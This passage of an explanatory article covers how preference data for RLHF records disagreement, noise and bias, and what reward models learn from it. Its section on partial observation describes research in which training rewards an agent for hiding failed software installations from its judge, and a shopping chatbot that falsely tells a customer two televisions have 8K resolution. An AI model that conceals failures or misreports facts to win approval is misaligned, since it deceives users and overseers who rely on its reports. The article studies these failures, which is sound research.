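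They tested this with a laptop that the robot should avoid and a harmless cup beside it. When the training data showed the robot moving away from both objects, every model learned to avoid the area around them. When the data showed the laptop moving away while the cup stayed put, a model that described each object's position relative to the robot's hand learned roughly the right rule. Two more flexible models marked too wide an area as dangerous, and an older method couldn't connect the danger to the laptop.

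In another test, the robot had to avoid the laptop only when it was carrying an open cup. The researchers provided movements that led away from the laptop when the cup was open, and specified that position made no difference when it was closed. The more flexible models learned this distinction best. The older method had no information about whether the cup was open, so it learned to avoid the laptop in both cases.

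Ngui and colleagues created all the training data themselves and have not yet run a study with other people. Their tests show that changes to the scene can resolve an ambiguity that the robot's movements leave, provided the person moves only the object that matters. If the person tidied the whole table, the cause would be ambiguous again.

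## What do the preference datasets behind language models show?

Robot researchers could check what their methods inferred because they had told people what to aim for. People who compare a chatbot's answers bring their own aims, and their choices are usually the only record of those aims. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), these annotators choose between two answers to the same request. A reward model learns to predict the choices, and a developer trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

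Suppose Ruth asks a chatbot where to have lunch. It gives two answers, one recommending the canteen and the other the noodle shop, and an annotator prefers the second. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it could have written two other answers. This randomness does little harm, since the annotator reads the same text that the reward model will score. Chance matters more later, when Ruth finds out whether the shop has a free table.

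The annotator labels the answer before anyone acts on it. This protects the label from outcome bias, but makes it depend on what the annotator expects to happen, which the dataset doesn't record.

Annotators can disagree because one of them made a mistake, the request was ambiguous or their tastes differ. They can also agree because they share a bias, such as a preference for long answers. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) groups the causes of disagreement by whether they come from the data, the task or the annotators, and separates systematic variation, which a model could learn, from random variation.

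### One formula for every disagreement

The standard reward model uses the Boltzmann formula for comparisons, with beta fixed at 1 and each answer's reward in place of a run's return. This is the Bradley-Terry model. If 70% of labels favour answer A over answer B, the best-fitting reward for A is log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85, higher than for B. This difference is the same whether every annotator wavers and picks A 70% of the time, or 70% of annotators always pick A and the rest always pick B.

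In 2017, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* allowed for carelessness separately by assuming that people answer at random 10% of the time, so the predicted probability of a choice never falls below 5%. The training loss for each label is −log of its predicted probability, so a label that contradicts a reward gap of 10 adds about 3 to the loss instead of 10. This limits how much one careless answer can distort the learned reward. But the error rate was the same for every person and question, so it couldn't represent a shared bias or a difference in taste. The standard formula today doesn't include this error rate.

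Developers now deal with much of the disagreement before training. *Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) reports that they usually combine several people's labels by majority vote. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) criticises the practice of discarding disagreement as error. It also reports that developers of major models have said almost nothing about their annotators' backgrounds or training since 2022, so outsiders can't check how the leading companies handle disagreement.

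Some developers now combine human labels with ones from language models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) checked several ways of labelling against a set of answers that people had already verified. Language models guided by human examples matched the verified labels better than people working alone, especially on objective questions. The paper also found that some preferences are ill-defined even with detailed labelling rules.

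### How often people disagree, and about what

Zhang and colleagues studied two datasets with several labels for each pair of answers. In MultiPref, four people compared each of about 10,000 pairs. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs, and three to five people rated each answer from 1 to 5. After setting aside pairs where everyone saw a tie or only a slight difference, they found that annotators disagreed about which answer was better in 39% of MultiPref pairs and 24% of HelpSteer2 pairs. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, agreement was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

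Three of the researchers then read 50 of these disagreements from each dataset and recorded the likely causes. The table shows the most common ones. A disagreement could have more than one cause.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 38% | 44% |
| Layout | 20% | 32% |
| Unclear request | 20% | 22% |
| Taste in writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in an answer | 14% | 24% |
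| Different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreements come from individual preferences rather than annotators' mistakes. The table makes it hard to defend a model that treats all disagreement as carelessness. But the researchers inferred the causes from the answers, without asking the annotators. Someone who chose the shorter answer may always like short answers, or may have been tired that day.

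Agreement can be higher elsewhere. In *TaP* (2025), pairs of people agreed on nearly 80% of 300 comparisons. This figure isn't directly comparable with the scores above, which subtract the agreement expected by chance.

Automated checks for bad labels give more varied results. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used Cleanlab, a program that flags labels that conflict with a model's predictions. It flagged 3.6% of the labels in HelpSteer, 39% in Anthropic's HH-RLHF and 48% in SHP.

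These figures don't show that nearly half of SHP is wrong. Pan and colleagues define the problem for single answers, each with its own label, but HH-RLHF and SHP consist of comparisons. A mediocre answer can rightly beat a poor one and lose to a good one, so its label is hard to predict without seeing the answer it was compared with. This may explain much of the gap between these datasets and HelpSteer, which uses ratings.

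### Asking the same person twice

Repeating a question can separate slips from stable differences between people. Two crowds could both give 70% of their labels to answer A. In one, each person has a 70% chance of picking A each time. In the other, 70% of people always pick A and the rest always pick B.

| Crowd | Labels for A | Two people agree | One person agrees with their earlier choice |
|---|---|---|---|
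| Everyone wavers | 70% | 58% | 58% |
| Everyone is firm | 70% | 58% | 100% |

Adding more annotators would never distinguish these crowds, but a few repeated questions would.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a small test of this kind. People compared answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories, where one answer used personal information about them and the other didn't. Ten of them returned three days later and judged 75 pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68% of the time overall, 74% for strong preferences and 59% for slight ones.

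If every pair were equally hard and no one called a tie, 68% agreement would mean that people chose their usual favourite 80% of the time. Some people may have changed their answer to a tie, which would make them look less consistent than they were. With so few comparisons, the gap between strong and slight preferences could also be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that a good deal of disagreement comes from individuals giving different answers to the same question.

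Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for inconsistency in two existing datasets that use 100-point scales. In one of them, PRISM, people rated chatbot answers, sometimes rating the same answer more than once. One annotator gave the same friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Ghafouri and colleagues examined 44 cases in which someone's rating of an identical answer changed by at least 15 points. They judged that 57% were "non-attitudes", where the person had no real preference to report, and that in another 32% the person seemed to have formed a preference on the spot. These percentages cover only the large changes, so they don't show how common such ratings are overall.

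In PluriHarms, people rate how harmful a request is. For pairs of requests that meant the same thing, 17% of people's ratings differed by more than 30 points. One annotator rated a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls at 100 in one wording and 0 in another.

The more consistent half of PluriHarms annotators gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, and leaving out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that the noise therefore makes the labels more permissive. The difference in ratings might also arise because someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues haven't tested whether filtering out inconsistent annotators improves reward models.

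In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two answers were. Their ratings were stable when they saw the same pair again after a long delay with the order reversed, but they agreed only modestly with one another, scoring 0.37 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. They seem to have disagreed mostly because each had their own consistent idea of similarity. Preferences may be less stable than these similarity ratings.

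Most large preference datasets can't support this kind of analysis because, as Ghafouri and colleagues note, the same person rarely rates the same answer twice.

### When annotators share a bias

Asking an annotator again can't reveal an error they make every time, and adding annotators can't reveal one they all share. Yang, Liwang and colleagues (2026), in *JABER*, describe a label that favours the longer of two answers and is approved by a second judge, then a third. If each judge is right 80% of the time and their errors are independent, two judges who agree have a 94% probability of being right. If both simply pick the longer answer, the second adds no information, so the probability stays at 80%. They prove that a method that wrongly assumes independence can become arbitrarily confident in a false label.

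This is a particular concern when language models do the labelling. In *TaP*, they agreed with one another more than 90% of the time, well above the rate for people. That agreement may reflect good judgement, or errors shared by models with similar training.

Having people check a model's labels doesn't necessarily fix this. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check an AI system's suggestions while extracting emissions figures from company reports. People accepted more wrong suggestions when they had to correct each error they flagged, and paying them for accuracy had no consistent effect. These questions had correct answers, but preferences can't be checked against a company report, so a similar bias in preference labels would be harder to detect.

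### Why pooled labels work like votes

Most reward models are trained on labels from many people. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use "hidden context" to mean anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as who the annotator was. They prove that a reward model trained on comparisons with hidden context ranks answers by their Borda count. An answer's Borda count, named after a voting system, is its average chance of beating the other answers.

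At the best fit, the reward model's predicted win rate for each answer, averaged over its rivals, matches the win rate in the training data. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, an answer with a higher reward has a better chance against every rival. The answer with the highest average win rate therefore gets the highest reward, however much the choice matters to the people who voted for or against it.

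Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that advises college applicants and can mention the Pell Grant, which helps students from low-income families in the US. Suppose the information has a value of 10 for the 20% of users who come from such families, and −1 for the rest, because it wastes their time. Mentioning the grant then has an average value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. But if all users pick the answer they prefer, 80% of labels favour leaving the grant out, and the reward model scores that answer log(4), or 1.39, higher. The scores would be the same if the information had a value of 1,000 for the low-income students.

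Luck can also be hidden context. Judges preferred the bad bet in 66% of comparisons because they saw its outcome, but the learner did not see the outcome.

The vote and the average produce the same ranking if hidden influences are independent and vary in the same way for every answer. Ordinary noise may meet this condition, but the grant doesn't, because it matters far more to some people than to others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

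Numerical ratings would recover the average if people could report exactly how much they valued an answer. A five-point scale only partly solves the problem, because a poor student can't rate an answer above 5, however much it matters to them.

### Learning a spread instead of a score

The remedy that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, gives each answer a range of possible rewards. In one version, the range is a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the probability that A beats B is

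Φ((μ_A − μ_B) / √(σ_A² + σ_B²))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. An answer that sometimes beats excellent rivals and sometimes loses to poor ones gets a large σ. Real datasets rarely compare one answer with many rivals, so the model has to learn the pattern from similar texts.

The method also calculates r², the share of the variation in reward that the text explains. A low value suggests that something hidden is affecting the labels. In HH-RLHF, annotators judged some pairs by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness labels and 0.77 for the harmlessness labels, but it fell to 0.53 when the two sets were combined without saying which was which, so the method detected the hidden difference in instructions.

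They then used the spread to make the reward model cautious, by scoring each answer near the bottom of its range. They tested this on jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. A standard reward model scored the harmful answer above the safe one in 25% of these cases. A cautious version of the new method did so in 13%, while its accuracy at judging helpfulness fell only from 68% to 66%.

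Zhang and colleagues found that standard reward models also give decisive scores when people disagree. One leading model gave the higher-scoring answer an average 76% chance of being preferred, even in pairs that most annotators had called a tie. A reward model that learned distributions was better at distinguishing pairs that annotators disagreed about from pairs they agreed on.

A wide spread is a useful warning, but it doesn't show what caused the spread, because differences in taste, careless labels and different guesses about what happens next can all produce the same σ.

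### Correcting for flipped labels

Another group of methods assumes that some labels are simply the wrong way round. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes one for direct preference optimisation, which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. If each label has a probability ε of being flipped, the corrected training penalty is

((1 − ε) × penalty for the label − ε × penalty for the opposite label) / (1 − 2ε)

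When flips really are random, this equals, on average, the penalty that the true labels would have given. For a single pair with many labels, the correction has the same effect as changing the share that favours an answer:

corrected share = (observed share − ε) / (1 − 2ε)

The guide suggests that an ε between 5% and 20% covers most real annotation noise. The table applies a 20% correction to four examples. The bias example assumes that the wrong answer gets three out of four labels, as in the experiment by Horter and colleagues.

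| Why the labels are split | Favoured answer | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random flips, 20% of labels | The better answer | 68% | 80% |
| Judges saw lucky results | The bad bet | 66% | 77% |
| Shared reasoning error | The wrong answer | 75% | 92% |
| Different needs | Leaving out the grant | 80% | 100% |

The correction solves a problem that only the first row has. In the next two rows, it makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer. In the last row, it treats every student who needs the grant as a mistake.

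Newer methods let the chance that a label is flipped depend on the content. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) estimates a separate flip probability for each pair. It assumes that noise usually comes from outside the person's judgement, such as from distraction or tampering, so it still treats consistent errors of judgement as preferences. Pan and colleagues let their reward model ignore a fixed share of labels, chosen because they clash with the labels on similar texts. This could remove labels that reflect minority tastes as well as careless ones.

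*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) used simulations to compare several corrections for flipped preference labels. When flips depended on the features of the answers and those features were skewed, the ordinary method learned the wrong balance between features. The new method reduced this error only slightly, from 0.591 to 0.566. No method could undo flips when the two answers were close in quality.

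Another option is to score each annotator's reliability. *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (2026) does this with MultiPref, which identifies its annotators. For HelpSteer2, which has no annotator IDs, the method uses each label's position in the list instead. Even with IDs, an annotator who often disagrees with the majority may be unreliable or may just have unusual tastes.

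### When the annotator sees only part of what happened

Chatbots increasingly run software and search the web, and the people who judge them may see only a summary. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) models a judge who forms a belief about what she didn't see. She compares runs by their apparent return, the average return of the runs she thinks could have produced what she saw. Ordinary training is based on the assumption that she saw everything, so it trains the AI system to increase its apparent return.

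In one example, an AI agent tries to install software on a user's computer and can hide the error message if the installation fails. Suppose an installation works half the time. Success is worth 6, a visible failure −5, a hidden failure −6 and doing nothing 0. An attempt is then worth 0.5 on average if the agent leaves failures visible, and 0 if it hides them.

A judge who sees no message can't tell whether the agent hid a failure or never tried. If she thinks a hidden failure is 10% likely, she rates the silence −0.6. Hiding failures then appears to be worth 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 0.6 = 2.7, so training favours it. Hiding them would look worse than openness only if she thought a hidden failure was more than 83% likely.

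The failed installation was bad luck, since the agent made the same attempt whether the installation succeeded or failed, but the training rewards the agent for concealing the failure. In an appendix, Lang and colleagues describe policies that "hide bad luck" and accept a loss to reveal good luck.

Their main theorem assumes that what happened fully determines what the judge sees. If training then favours a policy that isn't truly the best, that policy must have at least one of two faults compared with a truly best policy that training rejects. One is deceptive inflation, in which the policy looks better to the judge and makes her overestimate it more. The other is overjustification, in which the policy sacrifices real return so that she underestimates it less, as when an agent fills the screen with unwanted logs to prove that it did the work.

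A learner that is given the judge's beliefs can allow for them. In four small simulated tests, ordinary training never found the best policy, while a method given the judge's beliefs found it in three, once by luck. This method can still fail when two outcomes look identical to the judge, because her choices then reveal only the average value she gives to the pair. A real developer would also have to find out what each annotator believes.

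### Feedback after the consequences

Another approach is to ask people once they know what happened. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained some shopping chatbots on judgements given straight after a conversation, and others on judgements given after the judge had learned more about how the purchase turned out. Language models played the shoppers and judges during training.

The researchers then recruited 200 people to shop with one chatbot or the other. Each person had a requirement, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot about the products. They rated the service from 1 to 5 before and after learning whether their purchase met the requirement.

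| Chatbot trained on | Rating before | Rating after | True value of the decision | Regretted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate feedback | 3.74 | 2.65 | −0.16 | 64% |
| Feedback in hindsight | 3.69 | 3.71 | 0.43 | 23% |

True value was −1 for buying an unsuitable product, 0 for buying nothing and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product. In one example, the first chatbot falsely told a customer that two televisions had 8K resolution. Immediate ratings could not reveal this kind of fault, because people rated the two chatbots almost equally until they learned the facts.

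Hindsight works well here because the television's resolution was already fixed when the chatbot described it, so learning the truth corrects a false belief without adding any luck. Hindsight does add luck when the advice is about uncertain events. If judges compared one simulated result of the bad bet with the sure payment, the bet would again win 66% of labels. Ratings might not help either, because a bet rated 5 on nine days and 1 on the tenth would average 4.6. Judges would need to see the range of possible results, or at least the odds.

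Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *JudgmentBench*, point out that results can mislead, since a strong legal brief may lose because of the facts or the judge's preferences. Without any information about who won a case, lawyers compared documents that a language model had written at three intended levels of quality. Their individual comparisons matched the intended order 67% of the time, compared with 54% for scores from detailed checklists.

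### What users report, and what they don't

Ratings from ordinary use sometimes reflect consequences, but only those the user has noticed. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, had rated with a thumbs up or down. Conversations that could distort someone's beliefs, values or actions got a larger share of positive ratings than average.

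The share of positive ratings was well below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or judgement on Claude's advice. Many of these users expressed regret, for example after sending a message that Claude had written. However, the share stayed above average when users had adopted a false belief. Users who don't know that Claude has misled them have no reason to complain.

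These are correlations. The study had no ratings of other answers Claude might have given, and it could detect regret only if the user returned to the same conversation to express it. In a separate test with artificial prompts, a reward model used to train Claude neither strongly favoured nor strongly discouraged such answers, so the bias in raw ratings doesn't necessarily carry over into training.

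Other consequences appear too late for any rating to capture. *Tailored to you* (2026) cites evidence that people report following a chatbot's advice on health, careers and relationships after talking to it for 20 minutes. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes a month-long experiment with chatbots designed either to seek a relationship with the user or to avoid one. People felt better while talking to the relationship-seeking chatbot, but showed no lasting gain in wellbeing. A rating collected during the conversation would record only the better mood.

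### What each dataset can separate

The table lists what some of these sources record besides a choice or rating, and what this can help to separate.

| Source | Extra information | What it can help to separate |
|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | Several labels per pair, with annotator identifiers | Agreed pairs from divided ones, and one annotator's habits from another's |
| HelpSteer2 | Several labels per pair, without identifiers | Agreed pairs from divided ones |
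| HH-RLHF | Whether the label was for helpfulness or harmlessness | Different instructions from other disagreement |
| PRISM and *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* | Some repeated judgements by the same person | Wavering from stable preferences |
| Claude's user ratings | Later events, if the user mentions them | Regretted advice from advice that pleased at the time |
| The shopping study by Liang and colleagues | Ratings before and after the facts are known | False beliefs about a product from real satisfaction |

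None of the datasets records what odds the annotator had in mind, although the 2026 trial with the cartoon elf showed that a single question can measure such a belief at least roughly. Only the last two datasets record what happened after someone followed an answer.

Suppose most annotators prefer the answer that sends Ruth to the noodle shop. Labels from several annotators would show how widely they share this preference, and asking each annotator again would show whether they hold it consistently. Neither would show whether they think noodles are worth accepting only a 10% chance of lunch or believe that the shop usually has a table.
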